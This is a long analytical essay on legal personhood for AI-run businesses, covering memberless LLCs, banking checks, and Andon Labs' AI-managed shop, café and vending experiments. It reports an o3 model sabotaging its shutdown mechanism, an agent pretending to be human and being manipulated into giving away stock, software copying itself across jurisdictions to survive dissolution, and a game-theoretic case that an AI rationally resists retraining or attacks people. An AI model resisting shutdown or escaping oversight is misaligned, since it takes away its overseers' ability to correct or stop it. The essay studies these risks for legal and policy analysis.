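Even the original rules were written for companies with people in them, and the Treasury's guidance assumed that every company would have at least one individual to report. If the founder remained the sole member of her LLC, she would report herself. In an LLC with a thousand equal members, none would reach 25%, and it would be hard to name anyone with substantial control. When two companies own each other and follow the same software, there may be no individual to name.

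If companies had to report who controls them, a truthful answer of "nobody" would help the government identify which companies to look at. But a dishonest founder would falsely name someone, such as a cousin. The United Kingdom has the same problem with its public register of people with significant control.

### Would it take an overhaul of business law?

Bayern thinks that preventing autonomous companies would take "a fundamental overhaul of business law", mainly because nobody could clearly distinguish them from conventional ones. A large company already runs on procedures that no single person controls, and he suggests that conventional businesses may be "a quaint form of artificial intelligence".

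This is a good argument against banning "autonomous" companies, since a judge would have to decide how much autonomy was too much. It is weaker against a specific requirement. A statute could require every company to have a natural person with both the legal power and the technical ability to stop its software. The judge would then decide a question of fact, such as whether this woman could have stopped the translation agent on the day it sent the faulty lease or had given away the password.

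Several countries already require something similar. British companies need at least one human director, and German and Swiss law also put human beings in charge of companies. None of these countries had to abandon limited liability or freedom of contract to do it. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* proposes a compromise for the United States: corporations would keep human managers, and AI could manage only private firms that are not corporations. That might protect investors in large public companies, but it would still let AI manage LLCs, the form that Bayern's technique needs.

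One state acting alone would mostly lose registrations to its neighbours. Congress would not have this problem, because the internal affairs doctrine does not prevent it from setting a national minimum. It set one in 2002, when it required the chief executive and finance chief of every public company to certify the company's financial reports personally, wherever the company is incorporated. A federal rule on human control would intrude heavily on an area that Congress has usually left to the states, but Congress could enact it as a single statute added to existing company law.

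Enforcing the law would be harder. The controller must have a reason to use her power, or she will be in charge in name only. Making her personally liable if she knowingly lets the software break the law would give her a reason, but it would also make the job expensive to fill. A lighter rule would make her liable only for falsely declaring that she could stop the software, and would cost honest companies almost nothing.

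Registration could help with the next step if companies had to declare each year who their controller is and whether software makes most of their decisions. Officials could not check millions of declarations, but they could check those of a company that had just harmed somebody. A false declaration would be much easier to prove than a general lack of human control.

A court could then dissolve the company. Wyoming already lets any "interested party" ask for this when no natural person controls a DAO, and extending the rule to ordinary LLCs would close the most obvious loophole. Outsiders would need that right because a company without people has no members to complain. Someone would also have to take over the assets. A receiver could collect the translation company's bank balance and web address fairly easily, but not cryptocurrency whose key only the software had.

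Dissolving the company would not switch off the software either. If copies were running on rented computers in another country, one of them could pay a formation service to set up a new company the following week. The old company would lose its name, its unpaid invoices and its reputation, which would seriously hurt a translation business with regular customers but hardly affect LoPucki's brokerage for assassins.

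A requirement of human control would therefore work best on companies that want to stay in business openly. Bayern is right that it would not make AI-run companies impossible, but most company law is also weak against determined fraud, and legislatures still find it worth having. A founder who puts her cousin's name on the form also has to satisfy people other than the registrar, starting with the bank, which checks the cousin's identity before opening the company's account.

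## What do AI-run businesses still need people for?

A company directed by software can own property and make contracts, so the software does not need another legally recognised person or entity to do this for it. It still needs people to provide things such as bank accounts, computing power, premises and repairs. The AI-run businesses that journalists have examined most closely depend on people both legally and practically. Their legal entity is an ordinary company with human owners, and its staff do much more than paperwork.

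### Andon Market

Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs, a startup that puts agents in charge of real businesses to see how they fail, signed a three-year lease. It gave Luna a starting budget of $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to open a profitable shop. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

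Andon Market's website called the shop "AI-owned" and quoted "Luna, Owner". Luna also told Sherwood News that it owned the shop. Legally, Luna owns nothing. Andon Labs employs all the workers, with guaranteed pay, and Moneywise reports that its co-founder Lukas Petersson told USA Today "we did have to sign the lease". The rent is reportedly $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, which is nearly three times Luna's budget. Even if software could sign a lease, few landlords would accept a tenant with so little money and nobody to guarantee the rent.

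Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, lists what the agent can use: the bank account, purchasing and sales records, email, a phone system, the website, and tools for hiring and scheduling. Having access to the account doesn't make Luna the owner of the money, just as controlling a cryptocurrency key doesn't give someone title to the coins. Luna also relied on the company's identity when it advertised for staff, uploading the business's articles of incorporation to get the job listings published, according to Claw Times.

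It is harder to establish how much Luna decides alone. The post describes orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with local artists and changes to the staff schedule, all without prior human approval. Luna refers problems such as a broken checkout tool to people at Andon Labs, whom it calls "the Board". But Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who thought people had to "rubber stamp" every decision. Luna can probably place small orders unchecked, but not larger ones. The post is promotional, and a language model's description of its own independence is not strong evidence.

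The shop has lost money. LobsterBlog puts the balance at $61,186 after five months, and SFGate reported about $60,000 in September, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI model. Which expenses come out of that balance is unclear, but it has fallen by almost $7,800 a month. At that rate the money would run out in about eight months, with roughly two years left on the lease. The landlord could then pursue Andon Labs for the rent. If the tenant were a memberless LLC with no other assets, the landlord would be left with a vacant shop and a claim the company couldn't pay.

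### A dismissal and two broken mugs

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Andon Market dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The headline is only loosely accurate. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. LobsterBlog adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a manager made clear that they wanted it. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

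A wrapper would have solved the legal part of this problem, since a company directed by Luna could have employed the worker and ended the contract. Luna would still have needed a reminder that the policy existed. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. One of the shop's employees told Pirate Wires that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

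The staff also deal with Luna's mistakes on the shop floor. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in its photographs for a loose coaster and asked a clerk named Felix to remove it. In an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted by Slashdot, Felix called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

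The shop also had trouble because Andon Labs made people depend on the software for something people do better. When two doctors from a Boston hospital visited in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. A clerk with a card reader could have completed the sale in a minute.

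### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

A conventional company is again behind the agent. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* found that the café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator. *AB* means it is a limited company, and Swedish law requires limited companies to have a board of human beings. Mona therefore could not legally have been the company's only decision-maker, whatever happened in practice.

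Mona's mistakes at the café were mostly about the physical world. Willison (2026), drawing on Andon Labs' own report, recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It responded to spoiling tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Catching these mistakes took no legal expertise or much intelligence, but it did require someone in the kitchen.

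### Project Vend

Vending machines are easier, and the agents have done better with them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, an experiment called Project Vend. According to the instructions Willison quotes, Claudius was the "owner" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Both statements were a kind of role-play, because a program cannot own a shop or go bankrupt. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

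In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The second phase began with a switch from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0, according to the unofficial summary *Project Vend*. The experimenters also gave the agent a customer database, better inventory tools and a way to send payment links, and expanded the business to New York and London. Revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors, The Next Web reports.

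These businesses were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine before costs. They were also easy to exploit. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent running their office machine into giving away all its stock, and it ran out of money.

By June 2026, Petersson was saying that he did not "actually think humans can do much better" than the machine at Anthropic. He sells this technology, but his claim is plausible for a business with a few dozen products and friendly customers. Before a conference that month, Andon Labs had an agent buy supplies for *Fortune* while about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to trip it up. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, an improvement on Claudius. But when dozens of requests came in at once,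 it lost some orders, recorded others as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent was "really good" with a single task but overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

AI models do better in simulations. IntuitionLabs reports that leading models in 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, compared with $844 for a human. However, results varied a lot between runs, and some models broke down on long ones. The simulation also leaves out real-world difficulties such as machine jams and journalists as customers.

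All of this evidence concerns particular models, and better ones keep arriving. Luna's losses show only what Sonnet 4.6 did with one shop in 2026. Petersson guesses that AI can already run a vending company, might run something like Walmart in two years, and might manage health care in five. He offered no method for these estimates, but they reflect a reasonable view that the obstacles are regulation and the unpredictability of physical work, not a lack of intelligence.

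### Truth Terminal

A business with no premises or stock avoids many of these problems. Truth Terminal, an AI account on X created by the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey, became wealthy in 2024 without selling anything. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July, and in October somebody launched a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a joke religion the account had been posting about. People sent GOAT to a wallet associated with the account, the account promoted it, and the price rose. The holdings were soon worth more than $1 million.

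Ayrey controlled the wallet of Truth Terminal, which newspapers called the first AI millionaire. He planned for a nonprofit, the Truth Collective, to hold the wallet and the account's intellectual property until the law allowed an AI to own them. This is a conventional wrapper, run by people. It can give the money a legal owner and a purpose, so that Ayrey's creditors or heirs have less claim to it, but the software still can't spend anything unless the people with the keys agree to send it.

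The case shows that an AI system can attract money without a company, a bank account or much practical ability. But most of the money came from speculators who liked the story, and few other agents are likely to attract money this way.

### What a bank asks

Most businesses need a bank account, and a company's legal capacity to hold one does not oblige any bank to provide it. Under a US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018, banks must ask most companies two questions about the people behind them:

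1. *Who owns the company?* The company must name every individual who owns 25% or more of it. There can be at most four, and there may be none.
2. *Who runs it?* The company must name one individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing it, such as a chief executive. There must always be an answer.

The bank collects each person's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verifies their identity. The 2025 exemption that freed American companies from reporting their owners to the Treasury did not affect these checks.

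The founder of the translation business can answer both questions with her own name while she is the sole member of her LLC. An LLC with a thousand equal members, or one of two LLCs that own each other, can truthfully leave the first answer blank. The second question is the obstacle for both kinds of LLC, because the company must name an individual and an AI agent is not one.

But the rule does not ensure that this person has any power. The bank has to verify the cousin's identity, but it may generally accept the company's word that he runs the business, unless it has reason to doubt it. So the rule makes a software-run company find a cooperative person, which is much weaker than requiring human control. The cousin would be taking a risk, since knowingly lying to a bank to get an account can be a crime.

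The tax authorities are stricter about naming an individual. An LLC normally needs a tax number before it can open an account, and the Internal Revenue Service requires the application to name a "responsible party", who must be the individual who ultimately controls the company and not a nominee. The company must report any change of responsible party within 60 days. If a founder withdrew from her LLC and left the software in charge, the company would have no individual to name.

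Timing may help her more than any clever legal structure. If she opens the account while she is the member and then leaves, the company doesn't lose the money that day. The bank may not notice until it next reviews the account or something looks suspicious. It will then ask questions, and it can close the account if nobody suitable answers. A company that had to pay freelancers that week would have a serious problem, even if the courts regarded it as validly formed.

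### Payment systems for agents

Several firms now make it easier for software to spend money. Valliani (2026) reports, in an interview published by the cryptocurrency network Solana, that Visa, Mastercard and Stripe launched payment systems for AI agents within months of one another. MoonPay offers a card that lets an agent spend stablecoins, whose value is meant to stay steady, at any shop that accepts Mastercard. Meow, a financial technology company, lets agents open business accounts and issue corporate cards.

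An agent can automate the paperwork of opening an account through Meow, but the customer is still the business, and the bank must identify the people behind it no matter who fills in the application. With card payments, the agent likewise spends money from an account that belongs to someone else. These systems let agents make purchases without a person approving each one, but they still require an account holder. Andon Labs' new product Pion, which offers agents banking, email, a phone and a browser so that they can run other people's companies, also depends on somebody having a business to hand over.

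Stablecoins avoid more of the checks. Software can create a wallet in less than a second without anyone asking for a passport. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets programs buy online services without either side needing a bank or a card. A program requests some data or computing time, the server replies with a price, and the program signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request.

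Suppose the translation agent earns $3,000 a month in stablecoins, pays $400 of it for computing power and $1,500 to freelancers, and saves the rest. If its suppliers all accept stablecoins, it can operate indefinitely without a bank account. But it would need dollars to pay taxes, and an exchange that turns stablecoins into dollars has to identify its customers. The largest stablecoin issuers can also freeze the coins in a particular wallet, and a US law passed in 2025 requires issuers to be able to do so when they receive a lawful order.

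The agent also depends on the firms that supply its computing power and its model. Buying from them is legally simple because a company can be their customer, but they can raise prices, change terms or withdraw the model. An agent that uses an open model, which anyone can download, can switch cloud providers more easily than one that relies on Claude. It still has to run on someone else's machine unless its company buys one and pays to house it.

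An AI-run business may also need people's money to cover its computing costs. Andon Market has a corporate card and a bank account, but its revenue falls far short of what Luna costs to run, so payment technology would not help it much. For now it survives on money that people gave it.

### What a company can buy

An LLC would change some of these dependences more than others:

| What the business needs | What an LLC provides | Where people remain |
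|---|---|---|
| A party to leases and contracts | The company itself | Landlords may want a guarantor |
| An owner for money and stock | The company itself | None required by ownership alone |
| A bank account | A customer for the bank | A named individual |
| Computing power and a model | A customer for the supplier | The supplier can end the service |
| Physical work | An employer | Staff do the work |
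| Correction of mistakes | A way to pay for supervision | Somebody must notice the mistake |
| Money to start and to cover losses | A place to put it | A founder, donor or lender must supply it |

A business can depend on workers without being controlled by them, because when one leaves, the owner can hire another. A company directed by software could do the same. The agent Luna has already advertised a job, interviewed candidates by phone in five to 15 minutes and made an offer. But some people are difficult to replace, such as the founder who can rewrite the operating agreement, the cousin whose name is on the bank account and the engineer who holds the passwords, and any of them could bring the business to a halt.

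Supervision is the hardest need to meet by hiring. The software could pay a consultant to review its work, but it would have to recognise that it needed one, choose somebody competent and follow advice that conflicted with its own decisions. Luna, for example, had a sensible attendance policy but failed to check it. Andon Labs could correct this because it was the employer and could give Luna instructions rather than advice.

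The translation business needs much less help from people than a shop does, because it has no stock or kitchen and its freelancers can check legal terms from anywhere. With a valid LLC, enough paying customers and suppliers who accept stablecoins, it might run for months without its founder. It would need her if a bank wanted to speak to somebody, a cloud provider suspended the account, or the agent began making the same mistake in every lease it translated and nobody corrected it.

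## Does lack of legal capacity keep AI dependent on people?

An AI system that cannot own property or make contracts seems to need somebody who can. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain systems on which AI agents could do business, argues that an agent cannot get banking services or enter binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor it. On this view, even an agent that works through a shell company or a trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

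If that is right, people have a simple safeguard against AI-run businesses, because whoever lends the AI a legal identity can take it back. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system cannot own property or make contracts.
2. Running a business requires both.
3. So every AI-run business needs a principal, a legal person on whose behalf the AI acts.
4. The principal can withdraw, redirect the AI or stop it.
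5. So people keep control of AI-run businesses.

Wherever the law has ruled on the question, AI cannot own property or make contracts. That does not by itself make AI dependent on people, because the principal it acts for only has to be a legal person, and a company is one. It is also doubtful that every business needs an owner, or that every owner can stop the business she owns.

### Doing business without owning anything

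An agent that has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can transfer the coins whether or not it has title to them. LoPucki gives the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. The program needs no company to commit the crime or collect the ransom, but it would have trouble spending the money. On its own it could not lease premises, open a bank account, contract with legitimate businesses, sue anybody or order goods from Amazon. Most of these limits, described in 2018, still hold, but software can now buy data and computing time with stablecoins.

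The program could pretend to be human. LoPucki considers this a poor substitute for a company, because inventing a person requires fraud, somebody may discover it at any time, and business contacts expect to meet the same person again. A company can send a different employee to every meeting without raising suspicion. Fake video has since made personal appearances easier to stage, but inventing a person would still require fraud.

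A business with no legal owner also has more to lose as it grows. If the translation agent makes a $25 profit on each order and a thief takes $500 from its wallet, it can replace the money with 20 orders. If the thief takes $500,000, the agent loses years of savings and cannot ask a court to freeze the coins. Good security makes theft less likely, but an agent with that much money would be much safer if a company owned it. Software can trade without legal capacity, but it has more reason to work through a company as its earnings grow.

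### The principal can be a company

Some lawyers recommend giving AI a corporate principal. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a "proxy agency", a European limited company whose operations an AI system directs. The company is the legal subject, and human-controlled entities keep the formal liability. This arrangement involves people by design, but an American LLC that has no members, or whose only member is another LLC, may involve no people at all.

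LoPucki suggests that a founder could keep anyone from reclaiming the business later by setting it up through a separate company. That company would give up any claim to ownership, transfer its remaining rights and then dissolve, so no heir or creditor could trace a claim back through it. This would also help protect the founder from liability for failing to supervise the software afterwards.

An owner might even lose control unintentionally. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) imagines an owner called Parent and a system called Orphan AI. While the system is Parent's property, Parent is responsible for its use as a tool. Under existing rules, Orphan AI could not set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it, though in theory it might create an LLC or partnership without them. If the law let it form "Orphan, Inc." and take the profits, the new company would end Parent's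 control. Parent might have been unable to foresee this or prevent it through responsible programming. Somebody would still have to sign the formation papers, but commercial formation services routinely do that for strangers.

One reply is that the company owns the money and the AI still owns nothing. This is correct, and it matters a great deal when a person has power over the company. A founder who is the sole member can take the surplus for herself, and the software has no standing to sue. *How to Count AIs* accepts that the same could happen in its proposed A-corp, a company owned by people and run by AI systems. An owner who disliked how the AI used the money could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. If the business was doing well, the owner might choose to let the AI spend some of the profits on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

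A company with no members has no member who can overrule the AI, so the AI decides how the company spends its money. Its lack of legal capacity makes little difference unless a person with authority over the company disagrees with its decisions.

### Can a human principal stop it?

A human principal may have full legal power over a company but not use it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers two ways of linking an AI system to a person. An owner would treat the system as property, while a guardian would manage its affairs, much as an adult does for a child. Neither arrangement works if nobody can identify the owner or guardian. An owner may die while the system keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous companies. Death is probably the easier problem, since the owner's heirs would have some legal claim on the business, but they would need to know it existed to act on that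 claim.

Living owners may not know what their software is doing. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring staff. After her initial instructions, they work without human oversight. One agent pitches to investors using glowing forecasts, which might amount to fraud. She could shut down the whole team immediately, but she may not find out what the agent told investors until one of them sues.

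A person who uses an algorithm may also have reasons not to check what it does. LoPucki points out that someone can give an algorithm a general goal, such as making money, and let it choose the means. If the algorithm then arranges a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the person intended it, though they might still prove recklessness.

Other people give up control for respectable reasons. Bayern imagines a memberless organisation whose software awards grants for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its organisers might want the software to decide so that none of them could favour a friend. Letting one of them overrule it at will would defeat much of that purpose.

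Legal power is most useful to a principal who knows about a problem and wants to act. Suppose the founder of the translation business has lost the password to her system. The cloud provider's customer is her LLC, so if she can show that she is authorized to act for it, she can tell the provider to suspend the account, whereas a stranger could only ask. Formal ownership can help a person recover technical control if the software runs on machines she knows about and has not copied itself elsewhere.

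The software might also resist being shut down. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". The experiment suggests that it is risky to rely on a model to carry out its own shutdown. It is less relevant to a cloud provider cutting off a server, which does not require the model's cooperation.

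### Courts, banks and suppliers

Outsiders can sometimes stop an AI-run company even if no principal can. The state can still regulate, sue or dissolve a company without members, so Bayern doubts that people also need to oversee every company from the inside.

Court oversight is a form of human control, but it is much weaker than an owner's. A founder can stop her software on a bad feeling, while a court needs a legal ground and somebody to bring the case, and it usually acts after the damage is done. A court can also act only against the company before it. LoPucki imagines software that runs three identical companies in three jurisdictions. If one court revokes the first company's charter and another seizes the second company's assets, the third can keep operating and make more copies.

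He applies the same reasoning to bans. Suppose ten governments are each 90% likely to forbid companies run by software, and the software forms a company in each country. On average, one company would survive. If the governments decide independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 65%. Governments often copy one another, as American states have done with their bills on AI personhood, so the real chance would probably be lower, though the software could raise it by choosing its countries carefully.

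Banks and suppliers can refuse a customer without a court's permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that would make their refusals automatic. Every AI agent would need a registered owner and a digital credential, and an agent with unclear ownership could not register. If an agent lost contact with its principal, its credential would expire or it would miss too many required check-ins, and every business in the system would then refuse to deal with it.

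*How to Count AIs* proposes legally requiring businesses that deal with AI agents to make such checks, and suggests that those that don't could share liability for any harm. It predicts that a voluntary system would fail because checks cost money and delay sales, and because a business that doesn't check can't be blamed for what it didn't know.

Either system would make the dependence argument much stronger than it is today. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* attaches each obligation to a legal person, so a memberless LLC might qualify as the agent's registered owner if the courts accept it as a legal person. *How to Count AIs* avoids this problem by requiring identifiable human owners.

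Refusal by computing providers matters most, because an agent can go without a shop or a bank account for some time but cannot run without computing power. If one provider refuses, the agent may only have to move to another, but if all of them refuse, the business ends. This gives people a strong means of control that has little to do with who owns the translation company. It works only if providers notice the problem and are willing to lose a paying customer.

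### Keeping ownership but losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy while still formally owning it, even if no AI system ever rebels or breaks the law. It says economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Economies and governments have also always needed human work, so they could not neglect people too badly without failing. This second protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

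AI that did most jobs more cheaply would remove this protection. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages disappeared, most people would lose the money that lets them influence what companies produce.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain rich through shares or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions and a growing part of the economy serves other AI systems. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Owning capital may not prevent either outcome. They cite an essay by Millidge that compares today's owners of capital with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution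 in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

For a single company, the pressure comes from competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that let AI decide. Suppose the translation business charges $60 an order and spends $35 on computing power and freelancers, which leaves $25. If the founder also checks every order herself, at a cost of $15 in her time, she makes $10. Then a rival that checks nothing cuts its price to $48. If she matches it, she makes $13 on an unchecked order and loses $2 on a checked one, so she can't afford to keep checking orders even though she still has full legal power to supervise the agent.

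The cost of mistakes could change this calculation. If one unchecked translation in 1,000 leads to a $30,000 judgment, each order carries an expected cost of $30. A check that costs $15 and catches two-thirds of those mistakes saves $20 an order, so it pays for itself, but only if the business will have to pay its judgments. A company with $400 in its account can lose at most $400, so the same check saves it about 27 cents an order. Whether competition drives out human supervision therefore depends partly on company law. Capital requirements, compulsory insurance and personal liability for owners would make it more expensive to leave software unsupervised.

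The AI-run businesses that journalists have examined show little sign of this pressure. At Andon Labs' shop and café, human attention has mostly prevented losses, so a competitor with less of it would probably have done worse. That could change quickly as models improve.

Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership of assets as a possible remedy, but expect such measures to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more money a restriction costs businesses, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. The existing rule that AI cannot own property costs businesses very little, because a company can own the property instead. This helps explain why the rule has lasted and why it does so little to preserve human influence.

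Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one are too deterministic. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. He borrows an image from the history of warfare, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

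The history of laws on AI-run companies partly supports Jedlička's objection. Wyoming required human control of its DAOs within a year of allowing algorithms to manage them, and a congressional committee chairman began questioning Delaware's draft before anyone had introduced it. But neither state's rules apply to ordinary LLCs, and the Treasury has stopped asking American companies who controls them. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance more than Jedlička suggests, and they expect companies to spend their growing wealth on lobbying against it. Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but he does not show that the opposition would win. He thinks conflict over the arrival of advanced AI might be among its most disruptive consequences.

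*How to Count AIs* responds that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few large AI developers. If AI-run companies earn them instead, governments can tax those companies and share out the money. Voters can also ban AI from critical industries, or allow an AI-run company to grow only after it has shown it can be trusted.

This response relies on voters keeping their power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. They compare a government funded by taxes on AI with one funded by oil. Oil-funded governments need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Norway is an encouraging exception, although it was a democracy before it found oil. A more troubling difference is that oil cannot lobby. American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on political campaigns, and LoPucki expects a company controlled by software would have it too.

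### The translation business under five arrangements

The founder's choice of legal form still greatly affects who can intervene in her business. The table compares five options. In the nominal-member version, 990 of the 1,000 members must agree to any change. The zero-member version assumes that a court accepts the company and that the founder has given up her economic rights. In every case the company itself is the party to a lawsuit, so the last column shows who decides to bring one.

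| Arrangement | Who can stop the business? | Who can take the profits? | Who can replace the AI? | Who decides to sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human owner | The founder | The founder | The founder | The founder |
| Nominal members | 990 members together, or a court if a member proves fraud | Members, if the agreement allows it | 990 members together | The software |
| Zero-member LLC | Nobody inside it; the state can dissolve it | Nobody | Only someone the agreement names | The software |
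| Wyoming DAO | A majority of members, or a judge if no human is in control | Members | Members, if the code accepts their vote | Members |
| AIC (Delaware's draft) | Its member, or the state during the trial | Its member | Its member | Its member |

Suppose the agent has begun to misread the clause about deposits in every lease, and the founder finds out on a Monday morning.

If a person owns the company, she can quickly switch off the agent, hire a human translator and compensate customers from the company's savings. The software depends on her legally, because she controls the company it works through, and practically, for the bank account and much else. The argument that a lack of legal capacity keeps AI dependent on people is sound in this case. Its weakness is that the owner might not find out about a problem, or might decide that she can't afford to stop using the agent.

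Under Delaware's draft, her own LLC would be the AIC's member and would have to be able to shut off the agent. The LLC could then run the business itself until it installed another agent. The AIC would always need a member, so it would remain legally dependent on one. But the software would depend on a human only while a human controlled the member, which the draft does not require.

Of the five arrangements, only Wyoming's DAO law requires a company to dissolve if no human being controls it. That rule keeps companies legally dependent on people more directly than the AIC does, but it does not guarantee that the founder can act on Monday. If she holds 50 of the DAO's 1,000 votes, she needs 451 more to dissolve it, and the other members may not read her messages. She could ask a judge to dissolve it for lack of human control, but that would be hard to prove while hundreds of people still had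 votes.

With 1,000 nominal members, she would have to persuade 990 of them, including at least ten of the 20 she paid to vote no. A member with evidence of fraud could go to court, but an honest mistranslation is not fraud, and the case could take months. The software needs members to satisfy the statute, but it hardly depends on their approval. If two LLCs owned each other instead, it would not depend on any human member.

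In the zero-member LLC, the software depends legally only on the company. It would lose its ability to own property and make contracts if the state dissolved the company, and it would still need customers, computing power and probably a bank. But the founder would have no more authority than anyone else. She could warn the customers, report the company to a regulator or ask the cloud provider to cut it off, but she could not force any of them to act.

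## Should AI systems have property and contract rights of their own?

Under all five arrangements, a company holds the rights, and the software at most directs the company. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving capable AI systems themselves the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make humans safer, because an AI that can trade under enforceable contracts has more to gain from peace than from attacking people. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue that giving AI almost any rights, even the kind companies have, would end with people losing control.

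### Why present law might lead to conflict

The case for rights concerns AI systems that can reason strategically, have moderate power, and have goals that conflict at least partly with people's goals. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of escaping human control but might fail if it tried. Salib and Goldstein consider GPT-4 too weak to fit this description, because its owner could turn it off instantly, and a system that could reliably overpower humanity too powerful. The argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious.

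Today an AI company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. The police and courts would take the company's side, so from the AI's point of view all of humanity is a possible opponent.

The model reduces this to two players, humans and AIs, who each choose to attack or to ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans':

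| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have received 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

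The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order assumes that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, that striking is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If a successful attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, for example, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it, so the two sides would need trust more than new rights.

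Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help in this model. It already expects people to shut it down, so a fine or a criminal penalty cannot make its position worse.

### Why a right not to be deleted is not enough

A more obvious reform would protect AI systems from the worst treatment, much as cruelty laws protect animals. The law might forbid a company to delete its AI but still let the company control all its working time. Humans can then exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI can attack or obey:

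| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. When they exploit it, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys and there is no war. But if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it would do better to attack them, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000.

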